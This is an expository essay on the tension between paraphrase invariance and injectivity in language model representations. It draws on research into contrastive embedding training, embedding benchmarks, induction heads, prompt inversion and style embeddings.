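# Paraphrase Invariance and Injectivity in Language Model Representations

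## What paraphrase invariance and injectivity require, and where they conflict

A language model is a program that takes a text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It does arithmetic on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so it first has to turn the text into vectors. This conversion is paraphrase-invariant if texts that say the same thing in different words get the same vector. It is injective if two different texts never get the same vector, no matter how close they are in meaning.

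A search engine looking for documents on a subject works better with paraphrase-invariant vectors, because it can match documents however they are worded. A program that has to quote a sentence back or flag a rude request needs the wording, which injective vectors preserve. Researchers who study a model through its vectors need to know which property those vectors have, because this determines what information they can recover from them.

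### Which vectors count as the representation

A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors one layer below. The vector at one position in one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in several studies of this question, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, 32 layers, and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each.

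Most of the work on injectivity concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, in which information flows only from left to right. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) write the last layer's states for a text x as a matrix H(x) with one row per token, where row t depends only on the tokens up to t. Only the last row, called the last-token state, depends on the whole text, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) therefore concentrate on this state in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

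A sentence embedding is a single vector for a whole text, usually from a model trained to put texts with similar meanings close together. It is often computed by averaging the hidden states at all positions. A text can also be represented by the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, a 2026 paper, sketches how a proof of injectivity for hidden states extends to those probabilities.

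"The representation" can mean any of these, and the answer can differ between them. Before the first layer, Llama's last-token state is just the vector for the final token, so every text that ends in a full stop has the same one. These states can differ only after the layers mix in information from earlier positions. Averaging can also remove differences between texts. For example, a text with states 1 and 3 has the same average as one with states 2 and 2.

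For the full set of states, exact paraphrase invariance is barely possible. Two paraphrases with different numbers of tokens have matrices with different numbers of rows, so the matrices can't be equal. Even at equal length, the first row depends only on the first token, so a paraphrase that opens with "Are" instead of "Does" would match only if the model gave those two words the same state whenever they opened a text. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the model computes its final last-token state from the full set of states at any layer. Two texts with different final last-token states must therefore have different full sets at every layer.

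### The definitions

Let f be the function that maps a text x to the vector or vectors a model computes for it at a chosen layer and position. Every claim below is relative to that choice.

A paraphrase class is a set of texts that are all paraphrases of one another. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Logical Representations of Sentence Meaning*, give the example of "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" and "Vegetarian dishes are served by Maharani", where Maharani is a restaurant. For the classes to be well defined, "means the same as" has to be an equivalence relation. That is, every text means the same as itself; if x means the same as y, then y means the same as x; and if x means the same as y and y means the same as z, then x means the same as z. Such a relation puts every text in exactly one class. Real synonymy may not meet these conditions, but we assume for now that it does.

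f is exactly invariant if f(x) = f(x′) whenever x and x′ belong to the same class. It is injective if f(x) ≠ f(x′) whenever x and x′ are different texts. A collision is a pair of different texts with the same vector, so an injective map has no collisions.

Near-invariance is a looser requirement. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, require the vectors of two paraphrases to lie within some small distance ε of each other, and the vector of a text with a different meaning to lie farther away. Without the second condition, a map that sent every text to the same vector would satisfy the definition.

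### Why no map can be both

Suppose some paraphrase class contains two different texts, x and x′.

- Exact invariance requires f(x) = f(x′).
- Injectivity requires f(x) ≠ f(x′).

The proof needs only one pair of paraphrases and assumes nothing about transformers or their training, so more dimensions or more data won't remove the conflict.

There are ways to avoid this conflict, but each gives something up. One is to define paraphrase so strictly that no two distinct texts qualify, but then exact invariance requires nothing. Another is to stop requiring that paraphrases have identical vectors. Shieber (1993), in *The Problem of Logical-Form Equivalence*, took roughly this position about logical formulas. He gives "John threw a large red ball" and "John threw a red ball that is large" formulas that differ in the order of their parts, and holds that the formulas mean the same because the sentences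 do. On this view, a system can keep distinct representations of one meaning as long as it can detect that they are equivalent. Detecting this may be hard, since even for ordinary first-order logic, no program can decide in general whether two formulas are equivalent.

### What each property lets one compute

Two facts about f carry much of the later argument.

If f is injective, then every function of a text x is also a function of f(x). Let g be any such function, such as the number of words, the language, or whether the third sentence is a lie. Each vector that f produces comes from exactly one text, so there is an inverse map, inv, with inv(f(x)) = x. Then g(x) = g(inv(f(x))), so we can find g(x) from the vector by recovering the text and applying g to it.

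Injectivity guarantees only that an inverse exists, in the sense that an enormous lookup table exists. As Słowikowski and Majewski write, recovery has a single correct answer, and the difficulty lies in computing it. The difficulty depends on which representation one starts from. Nikolaou and colleagues recover the text from the states at every position, working token by token and trying candidates until one reproduces the observed state. They hold that exact recovery from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but leave an efficient method to future work. Even after the text is recovered, computing g may still be very hard, because g can be any function of the text.

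The other fact is that if f is exactly invariant, every function of f(text) ignores wording. Suppose g(x) = h(f(x)) for some function h, and let x and x′ be paraphrases. Then f(x) = f(x′), so g(x) = g(x′). Later computation on f(x) alone therefore cannot recover any difference between x and x′.

In a collision that Nikolaou and colleagues describe, an engineer gives two vocabulary items exactly the same starting vector, so any texts that differ only by swapping those items get identical states. If the items are "sofa" and "couch", the model can still identify the object as something to sit on, but it has to give the same answer for both texts when asked how many letters the word has.

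Losing the differences within a class does no harm if no task depends on them. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021), which focuses on images, studies tasks of this kind. Its simplest example is a run of fair coin flips. Recording a thousand flips takes a thousand bits, while the number of heads fits in ten. The count doesn't preserve whether the first flip was heads, but it is enough to answer any question that ignores the order.

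Exact invariance does not guarantee that one can compute every function that ignores wording. For example, a map that sends all texts to one vector is exactly invariant but useless. Dubois and colleagues want a *maximal invariant*, a map that gives two inputs the same output if and only if they are equivalent. Such a map merges only paraphrases, so it keeps as much information as an exactly invariant map can.

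### A toy map

Near-invariance has not yet been placed under either heading, and a small example shows where it belongs. Each sentence x has a number m for its meaning and a number w for its wording, and f(x) = (m, e × w), where e is a fixed number that sets how much the wording counts. The example uses the two restaurant sentences and a second pair about seafood. The value of m is 0 for vegetarian and 1 for seafood, and the value of w is 0 for the active voice and 1 for the passive.

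| Sentence | e = 1 | e = 0.01 | e = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maharani serves vegetarian dishes. | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Vegetarian dishes are served by Maharani. | (0, 1) | (0, 0.01) | (0, 0) |
| Maharani serves seafood dishes. | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Seafood dishes are served by Maharani. | (1, 1) | (1, 0.01) | (1, 0) |

When e = 1, the map is injective. A sentence is then exactly as far from its paraphrase as from the sentence in the same voice about different food, so you could not identify the paraphrase from distance alone.

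With e = 0 the map is exactly invariant, each sentence collides with its paraphrase, and the grammatical voice is lost.

In the middle column, paraphrases are 0.01 apart, while sentences with different meanings are at least 1 apart. A plot of these vectors would appear to show two dots, so the map would look invariant. But the four vectors are all different, so the map is injective and the first fact still applies, since dividing the second number by 0.01 recovers the wording. In principle, the same would be true if e were a billionth.

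If every number is rounded to one decimal place, the column for e = 1 doesn't change. In the column for e = 0.01, each 0.01 becomes 0, which makes the column identical to the one for e = 0. After rounding, the map for e = 0.01 is therefore no longer injective and keeps only the meaning.

This depends on the separation margin, the smallest distance between the vectors of any two different texts in a set. Here it is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that an injective map on a finite set stays injective if each vector moves by less than half the margin, and that if vectors may move further, some disturbance causes a collision. The paper also shows that rounding causes no collisions if the rounding step is smaller than the margin divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. With two coordinates,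 the limit is about 0.7 when e = 1, so a step of 0.1 is safe. When e = 0.01, the limit is about 0.007, and the same step is far too coarse. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, since rounding to two decimals breaks it in the second case but still keeps all four sentences distinct.

Collisions can also occur outside toy examples, because computers store a model's numbers with limited precision. When von Strauss rounded the hidden states of a Llama model to 4 bits per number, some of the texts in his sample collided, but none did at 8 bits. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) explains that a transformer of finite precision can distinguish only finitely many inputs of a given length. A last-token state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2 to the power 65,536 possible values. Each token from Llama's vocabulary multiplies the number of possible texts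 by about 2 to the power 17, so before texts reach 3,900 tokens, there are more possible texts than possible vectors, and some texts must collide.

Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, so the count gives no reason to expect a collision between two documents that somebody wrote. It also doesn't imply collisions in the full set of states, because each new token takes about 17 bits to specify and adds 65,536 bits of state. But it does mean that injectivity over the real numbers, as in a theorem, is a different claim from injectivity on a chip with finite precision.

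So injectivity sets no minimum distance between representations. A general result in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) has the same limitation. A continuous map on a compact space is injective exactly when, for any input distance δ > 0, there is some ε > 0 such that inputs at least δ apart have outputs more than ε times as far apart as the inputs. The result doesn't limit how small ε can be. An injective model can therefore place paraphrases almost at the same point, or as far apart as texts on unrelated subjects.

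### What models do and what they should do

Much of the apparent disagreement about language models comes from confusing claims about what models are like with claims about how they should be designed. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last-token map is injective with probability one in idealised transformers with exact arithmetic. Someone could accept the proof and still think the result describes a defect, or want injectivity and worry that rounding takes it away.

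Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that injectivity gives a sound basis for research that reads information out of hidden states. They are right that the information is there, but the same is true of the toy map with e at a billionth, where hardly any practical instrument would find the wording. Observations that models treat paraphrases alike don't contradict the theorem, because they concern near-invariance, which is compatible with injectivity, as the middle column of the table shows.

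There are three competing views on how representations should be designed. Some hold that texts with the same meaning should get the same representation. Jurafsky and Martin call this the doctrine of canonical form and state it for logical formulas, where it lets a system store each fact once and match it against any phrasing of a question. Others hold that different texts should always get different vectors, so that no information needed for a later question is lost. A third group wants only part of the vector to stay the same when the wording changes.

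The third view is consistent with the proof because it involves two maps, one injective and the other invariant. Dasgupta and colleagues write the part as a projection P, an operation that keeps some directions of the vector z and discards the rest, with P(z + v) = P(z) whenever v is a shift that rewording alone produces. In the toy map, P keeps the first number. For any e above 0, the whole vector f(x) is injective and the part P(f(x)) is exactly invariant.

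## The case for mapping paraphrases to the same representation

Suppose someone trains a classifier to pick out sentences about vegetarian food, and the training data includes "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" but not "Vegetarian dishes are served by Maharani". If f is exactly invariant, the classifier has to treat the two alike, so one labelled example covers the whole paraphrase class. Without invariance, the classifier might need examples of many wordings.

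Mapping paraphrases to nearly the same vector gives a weaker guarantee than mapping them to exactly the same one. Suppose the classifier's score changes by at most 10 per unit of distance between vectors, and the vectors of paraphrases are within 0.01 of each other. Their scores then differ by at most 0.1, so the classifier can give a sentence and its paraphrase different answers only if both scores are within 0.1 of the cutoff.

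The same reasoning applies to consistency. If a model answers yes to a question and no to its paraphrase, at least one answer is wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a model has to map equivalent inputs to nearby regions to behave consistently, but this seems too strong. In the toy map with e = 1, paraphrases are a full unit apart, but a classifier that uses only the first number still treats them alike. Exact invariance, though, would make even a badly trained classifier consistent.

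### Search, clustering and grasping a content

Search systems usually compute the vectors of their documents in advance, a use that *Gemini Embedding* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists for Google's embedding model. When a query arrives, the system computes its vector and returns the documents whose vectors are most similar. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

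Unless a second model rechecks the results, nothing in this process learns to ignore wording, so differences in wording directly affect the ranking. In the toy map with e = 1, a search by distance can't pick out the paraphrase, and clustering could just as well group the sentences by grammatical voice as by food. I find this the most convincing argument for invariance, but it only supports near-invariance, because the ranking is the same whether the paraphrase is 0.01 away or 0.

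A more philosophical argument is that someone who understands that Maharani serves vegetarian dishes knows the same fact whether they heard it in the active or the passive voice. The fact has no grammatical voice, so a vector that encodes voice represents the sentence as well as the fact. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar claim about vision, that general understanding requires a model to separate "essence from nuisance".

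The argument shows that representing a sentence differs from representing what it says, but not that a model needs a vector for the content alone. People who have understood a remark often remember how the speaker worded it, and this doesn't make them understand it any less.

### The contrastive loss

Developers train near-invariance into sentence embeddings with a contrastive loss. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on an example, and training adjusts the model to lower it. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use a standard form. It takes a text called the anchor, a second text that should lie close to it (the positive), and n other texts that should not (the negatives):

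loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) / ( e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₁/τ) + … + e^(sₙ/τ) ) ]

Here s₊ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and the positive, and s₁ to sₙ are the similarities between the anchor and the negatives. The exponential turns each similarity into a weight greater than zero, and the fraction is the positive's share of the total weight. The loss is zero if that share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. The temperature τ is a fixed number, and smaller values make differences in similarity count for more.

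Take "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" as the anchor, with τ = 0.1 and some invented similarities.

| Text | Role | Similarity | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dishes are served by Maharani. | positive | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.731 |
| Maharani serves seafood dishes. | negative | 0.7 | 1,097 | 0.269 |
| The train was late. | negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0007 |

The loss is −log 0.731, or about 0.31, and nearly all of it comes from the seafood sentence. A small reduction in that sentence's similarity lowers the loss about 400 times as much as the same reduction for the train sentence. This is why developers look for hard negatives, texts that resemble the anchor but shouldn't match it. If training raises the paraphrase's similarity to 0.95 and lowers the seafood sentence's to 0.3, the loss falls to about 0.002.

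A constant map, which sends every text to the same vector, would minimize a loss that only rewarded closeness between paraphrases. It does not minimize the contrastive loss. Under a constant map all three similarities are 1, so each text has a third of the weight and the loss is log 3, about 1.1, which is higher than the loss we started with. The negatives in the denominator keep texts with different meanings apart, as Dasgupta and colleagues require.

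Gao and colleagues track the two requirements separately, using measures from Wang and Isola. Alignment is the average squared distance between the vectors of a positive pair. Uniformity is the logarithm of the average of e^(−2d²), where d is the distance between the vectors of two randomly chosen texts. Lower is better for both. A map that sends every text to the same vector scores 0 on each, which is the best possible alignment and the worst possible uniformity.

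Once a paraphrase's embedding is close to the original's, making the two identical barely lowers the loss. In the example, raising the paraphrase's similarity from 0.95 to 1 would lower the loss by less than 0.001. Embeddings can therefore keep some trace of the wording after training, perhaps enough to recover parts of the text.

### The choice of pairs

The formula has no term for meaning. If we label the seafood sentence as the positive and the passive paraphrase as a negative, the same similarities give a loss of 1.31. Training would lower this loss by pulling the two active sentences together and pushing the passive one away. The resulting map would keep information about grammatical voice and discard information about the food.

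Gao and colleagues trained the same model on different kinds of positive pair to measure how much the choice matters. They compared each version's similarity scores with human ratings and reported the agreement as a rank correlation out of 100.

| Positive pairs | Score |
|---|---|
| A sentence and one that it entails | 84.9 |
| Pairs of questions from the website Quora | 81.8 |
| Two captions of the same photograph | 81.4 |
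| Paraphrases made by machine translation | 78.7 |
| A sentence and one that contradicts it | 77.6 |

The paraphrases did barely better than the contradictions. Gao and colleagues attribute the success of entailment pairs partly to their quality, since people wrote them by hand, and partly to their low vocabulary overlap, 39% against 55% for the machine-made paraphrases. But one sentence can entail another without meaning the same thing. "Maharani serves vegetarian dishes" entails "Maharani serves food", but not vice versa. A model that learns to give such pairs similar representations learns to discard detail as well as wording. Using the contradictions as hard negatives restores some of that detail, and raised the score to 86.2.

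They also got 82.5 without paraphrases, by using the anchor itself as the positive. The two vectors then differ only because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network on each pass. When they switched off the same parts both times, the two vectors were identical, so the loss could only push other texts away. Texts with similar meanings drifted apart, and the score fell to 43.6. Much of the closeness between paraphrases must already have been in the pretrained model, and the dropout noise helped to preserve it.

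Current embedding models still use versions of this loss, but they train on pairs that are less like paraphrases. Lee and colleagues start with web pages, pairing each title with a passage. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, train Alibaba's model on about 150 million pairs written by a language model, then on about 12 million selected for quality. They precede each query with an instruction that states what should count as similar, so the same query can get different vectors for different tasks. Choi and Duerig (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, present a Google model that places text, images, video and audio in a single space, where a photograph can be a good match for a sentence without being a paraphrase of it.

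Labels can also be wrong. Another rewording of the anchor might turn up by chance among the negatives, and the loss would then push a true paraphrase away. Zhang and colleagues therefore leave out any negative whose similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1, which in the example means anything above 0.9. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) adopts the rule but exempts hard negatives that its developers have verified, so that the rule doesn't discard a correct negative just because the model currently gives the two texts a high similarity. Hard negatives also significantly reduced errors on the harder of two matching tests in *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026), which trains embeddings to match sentences with their translations.

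### How invariant current embeddings are

In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) had a language model reword the sentences in nine standard similarity tests and then rescored five embedding models. The average score fell by 3.9 points out of 100. The largest Qwen3 embedding model fell from 84.9 to 79.9, and a version with less than a tenth as many parameters lost slightly less. Some of the drop may come from rewordings that changed the meaning, since a model rated their similarity to the originals at 4.26 out of 5 on average.

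*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (Frank and Afli, 2026) is a broader test that also translates, lengthens and shortens the texts. English scores fell by 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 without the translations. People rated how faithful each new version was, and for most kinds of change these ratings correlated only weakly (about −0.2) with how far the embedding had moved. Embeddings shifted substantially even when people thought the meaning had survived. Larger models scored higher overall, but in the three model families tested, the gap between scores on original and altered texts stayed at around five points.

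So current embeddings are only roughly near-invariant, even though developers have trained them with this kind of objective for years.

### When a map ignores too much

The main objection to training for invariance is that it can make a model invariant to too much. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Jacobsen and colleagues built one around an invertible network, whose full output determines the image. The classifier bases its decision on only part of that output, one number for each class. They combined those numbers from one image with the rest of the output from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first image.

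They blame the cross-entropy loss, which rewards a classifier for predicting the right label but not for using every feature relevant to that label. The contrastive loss is also a cross-entropy loss, so the same concern applies. If all the negatives in a batch are about other restaurants, the model can identify the positive from the name "Maharani" alone and has little incentive to encode the food.

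Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) found something similar in language models in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*. They define a semantic collision as a text that a model judges equivalent to an unrelated one. This is looser than the earlier definition of a collision because the vectors need not be identical. With full access to the models, they constructed texts, many of them gibberish, that a paraphrase detector accepted as rewordings of real questions with 97% confidence on average. Such texts could mislead a search engine or a site that merges duplicate questions. Their definition also covers models that read both texts together, so not every result concerns sentence embeddings. The models are also several years old.

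The excess invariance in these cases was unintended. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied handwritten-digit classifiers that developers had deliberately trained to ignore small changes to the pixels. One classifier was proven to label 87% of test images correctly and to keep those labels under any change up to a set size. But changes within that limit can turn a 3 into a 5. On images altered in this way, the classifier agreed with people 60% of the time when an algorithm had made the changes and 12% when people had made them by hand.

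A defender of invariance can reply that these results show a problem with how the pairs were chosen, not with the aim of mapping paraphrases, and only paraphrases, to the same vector. The digit classifier learned to treat a 3 and a 5 as the same because its developers used pixel distance to decide whether two images showed the same digit.

I think this defense is right about the digits, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that better training examples might help. It is less convincing about semantic collisions. Developers can add gibberish to the negative examples, but there is far more gibberish than anyone could label. The defense is weakest against Jacobsen and colleagues' results, because their training labels were not the problem. The defender has to claim that hard negatives will force the model to use the neglected features, which requires finding a hard negative for every distinction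 that matters.

Tramèr and colleagues also prove a result that limits the reply. If a distance always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone with one labelled example of each class can label every other input by finding its nearest example. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as solving the whole classification task. The same holds for meaning if we treat each paraphrase class as a label, so a perfect set of pairs would require a perfect way of telling what texts mean. Imperfect pairs can still produce a useful search engine, so the reply does defend the aim, but it gives no reason to expect that a trained map will achieve it.

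### Properties that should survive rewording

Researchers can check paraphrase pairs without a full theory of meaning by comparing particular properties of the two texts. In *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022) call a property p invariant under a transformation t, such as translation or paraphrase, if p(a) = p(t(a)) for every text a. They list topic, sentiment, entailment, and the speaker's age and gender among the properties that should be invariant.

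To test this, they ran classifiers on texts before and after a transformation. Translating tweets from Spanish into English preserved their sentiment, but translation preserved perceived gender less well. Men wrote 52% of a set of Italian reviews, and one classifier attributed 56% of the originals and 64% of the English translations to men. Automatic paraphrasing of English reviews also made their writers seem more male. Paraphrasing another set of tweets sharply reduced the number that a classifier flagged as hateful, and in one case the tool had deleted the word "Savage" from an insult.

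These experiments test rewording tools and depend on imperfect classifiers. The results still matter for embeddings because developers use such tools to make positive pairs. If the paraphrase of a hateful tweet is no longer hateful, a model trained on the pair learns to ignore the hate.

An exactly invariant map can lose the speaker's age and gender, and better tools wouldn't recover them. If a young woman and an old man say the same thing in different words, the map gives both texts the same representation, which leaves no way to tell the speakers apart. The map can keep sentiment that is part of what a text says, but clues to who wrote the text are often only in the wording.

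## The case for keeping different wordings apart

The correct next-token prediction sometimes depends on a word that a paraphrase would replace. For example, two texts might be identical except that one contains "I saw a doctor" and the other "I saw a physician". Each continues with a request to repeat the sentence, followed by the start of a reply, "I saw a". The next word should be "doctor" in the first text and "physician" in the second.

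### The argument from prediction

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) write the next-token probabilities as p = softmax(Wh), where h is the final last-token state. The matrix W converts h into a score for every vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. W is the same for every text, so two texts with the same h get the same p. Texts that call for different next tokens therefore need different last-token states.

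Suppose the two texts are equally common and each word is a single token. A model that keeps the texts apart can give the right word a probability close to 1 in each case. A model that merges them has to use the same probabilities for both. If it gives "doctor" probability q, it can give "physician" at most 1 − q, so it can't give both words a probability above one half.

Developers train a language model to reduce the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the unit of this loss is the bit, and the merged model's average loss at this position is at least

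½ × (−log₂ q) + ½ × (−log₂(1 − q))

The merged model's average loss is smallest at q = ½, where it equals one bit. The model that keeps the texts apart has almost no loss here, so merging them adds about one bit. If nine texts in ten said "doctor", the best merged model would set q to 0.9 and its average loss would be only 0.47 bits. But its loss would be much higher on the rarer wording, at 3.3 bits for each "physician" text compared with 0.15 for each "doctor" text.

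The implication also holds in the other direction. Nazir and colleagues show that one can normally recover h from the probabilities, up to a fixed linear transformation. Two texts have the same final last-token state only if the model gives them the same next-token probabilities. Exact invariance of this state would therefore require the model to give the same next-token probabilities after every paraphrase, including after "I saw a".

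States that are very close but not identical can cause the same problem. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, studied long strings of repeated digits. They proved that repeating the last token once more changes the last-token state less and less as the string grows, assuming that information about position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of numerical precision at about 50 digits. Once rounding erases this difference, the model has to give both strings the same answer, even if the question is how many ones they contain. Adding a comma after every third digit kept Gemma's states apart. The researchers also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits.

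Those models date from 2024. A wrong count also doesn't show that the states had merged. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes models that represent the correct count internally but still give a wrong answer, because one block of the network produces a fixed wrong output.

### Looking back at earlier words

The last-token state doesn't always have to hold the word "doctor". Transformers have attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Suppose ten paragraphs about gardening come between the sentence about the doctor and the request to repeat it. If the choice of word has no effect on the gardening paragraphs, the last-token state can be the same for both texts while the model predicts those paragraphs. When the request comes, a head can retrieve the word from the position where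 it occurred. So the argument applies to the full set of states throughout, but to the last-token state only where the wording affects the upcoming prediction.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that do this kind of fetching. They took each head's output from a run in which the model could copy something from earlier in the text, inserted it into a run in which it couldn't, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right continuation. Some heads copied the exact next token, while others copied the meaning of a whole word. When the researchers disabled the token-copying heads by replacing their outputs with an average, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense strings but could still translate words. Disabling the meaning-copying heads in the same way made it worse at translation and synonyms, but it could still copy exactly.

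With 32 token-copying heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied verbatim. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". In the same experiment, Llama-3-8B replaced a loop in Python code with a shorter equivalent. A model that merged paraphrases would behave roughly this way, although here the exact words were still available at the earlier positions.

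Attempts to recover a hidden prompt from a model's output are consistent with this. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris and Zhao (2023) found that the probabilities for a single next token contain a surprising amount of information about the preceding text. Nazir and colleagues recovered more by using the probabilities from several steps of generation. Some words became recoverable only in later steps. In one case, the prompt's "afraid" became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". Because a trained recovery program can miss information, these results suggest when the wording is easy to read from the last-token state but don't establish when it is present.

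The argument also requires a model to distinguish only texts that are likely to continue differently. If every continuation is equally likely after two texts, a model can merge them without predicting any worse. This requirement seems much weaker than injectivity over all texts. Strictly speaking, there may be no two such texts, because a request for verbatim repetition can follow anything. If meaning were defined by continuations, "doctor" and "physician" would therefore not quite be synonyms. But if such a request follows one text in a thousand, merging the two words increases the average prediction loss by only a thousandth of a bit per text, and a model with limited capacity may do better to use that capacity for something else.

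Next-token prediction therefore puts pressure on a model to keep different wordings apart. The pressure is strong for names and quoted phrases, which texts often repeat, and weak for a choice between synonyms in a passage that nobody will quote. The representations can be close together, as long as the difference survives rounding and later layers can amplify it. This argument doesn't apply to sentence embeddings, which aren't used to predict the next token.

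### What wording conveys

Requests to repeat a sentence are rare, but wording affects what comes next in other ways. Someone who writes "myocardial infarction" instead of "heart attack" probably has medical training, and the rest of the text is more likely to contain technical terms. A message that opens in slang will probably continue in slang. The passive sentence about Maharani emphasizes the vegetarian dishes, so a reader expects to hear more about them.

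"She caused the car to stop" describes the same outcome as "She stopped the car", but it suggests that she did something other than press the brake. Linguists call this suggestion an implicature, something hearers infer beyond what a remark literally says. A model that has lost the wording can't predict that the next sentence will explain what she did.

These cases strengthen the argument from prediction, because keeping the wordings apart helps predict many of the words that follow. Register affects almost every next word a little, so the last-token state has to reflect it almost all the time. Someone who favors invariance could answer that emphasis and implicature are part of a sentence's meaning, so the sentences in these pairs aren't paraphrases, but this preserves exact invariance only by counting fewer sentences as paraphrases.

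Research on authorship partly shows how much information about wording current representations keep. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) tested 40 models on 96 datasets. Typical tasks are to decide whether two texts have the same author, or which dialect or period a text comes from. The table gives some of their results for English. A score of 100 in the last column would mean that a text by the right author always came first in the search results.

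| Representation | Overall score | Finding texts by the same author |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR-CRUD, an embedding trained to match texts by the same author | 50.8 | 77.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, a general model, averaged over all positions | 48.7 | 63.2 |
| E5-large-v2, a sentence embedding | 41.8 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, last-token state | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| Counts of words such as "the" and "you" | 36.5 | 43.1 |
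| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a sentence embedding | 34.7 | 35.2 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranks among the top five on a standard general embedding benchmark, but it did worse here than a method that counts common words. Training for similarity of meaning may suppress information about style, which would explain this result, although the models differ in other ways too.

The argument from prediction implies that the last-token state should reflect register, so this state's low score appears to count against the argument. But most of the tests compare whole vectors by similarity, so a feature that is present but small has little effect on the score. The last-token state may also depend mostly on which word comes next, while DeBERTa's vector averages over the whole text.

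Embeddings recognize authors partly by topic, since each person tends to write about the same things. On pairs of texts where topic helped, LUAR-CRUD scored 87 at telling whether the author was the same. On pairs where it didn't, LUAR-CRUD scored 61 and the best style embedding scored 66. These scores are the percentage of the time that a same-author pair gets a higher similarity than a different-author pair, so guessing would give 50. Wording carries information about the author, but these embeddings capture less of it than the overall scores suggest.

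In *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026) define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. They had a language model reword about a million Reddit posts, then trained a second model to rebuild each post from its rewording, together with an embedding of the post's meaning and a style vector. Training could change how the system computed the style vector but left the meaning embedding fixed, so the style vector had to supply the information missing from the rewording and the meaning embedding.

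The style vectors were trained without information about who wrote which post, yet they scored 74 on tests of whether two texts had the same author. LUAR, trained on labelled posts by a million authors, scored 78, and three other embeddings trained with labels scored between 70 and 73. A map exactly invariant to paraphrase would lose the features behind these scores.

The researchers acknowledge, however, that what counts as style depends on the meaning embedding. If that embedding misses a fact, the style vector can encode it instead. One test compared a sentence with another in the same style and with a paraphrase in a different style. The paraphrase's style vector was closer about three quarters of the time, so the style vectors still contain a lot of content. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) reports a different problem. When embeddings were split into content and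 style, the "style" part mostly captured a sentence's grammatical structure. It's easier to show that wording carries information about an author than to isolate that information in a separate vector.

### Recovering the original from a paraphrase

If a program could reconstruct the original wording from the meaning, merging paraphrases would lose nothing. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Mitigating Paraphrase Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors via Paraphrase Inversion*, tested something close to this by training Mistral-7B, a language model, to turn paraphrases of Reddit comments and of machine-written replies back into the originals. For each paraphrase in the test set, the model made 100 attempts.

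They measured success with BLEU, which compares the word sequences in two texts and runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The paraphrases already partly overlap with the originals, so the table includes the paraphrases' scores.

| Original and paraphraser | Paraphrase itself | One attempt | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text, paraphrasers seen in training | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
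| Human-written text, paraphrasers seen in training | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Human-written text, GPT-4 as paraphraser | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The trained model had never seen GPT-4's paraphrases, but they were easier to invert, apparently because GPT-4 had kept more of the original words. Being able to paraphrase didn't make GPT-4 good at inversion. When the researchers prompted it to invert its own paraphrases, its best attempts averaged 0.23, barely above the starting score of 0.21.

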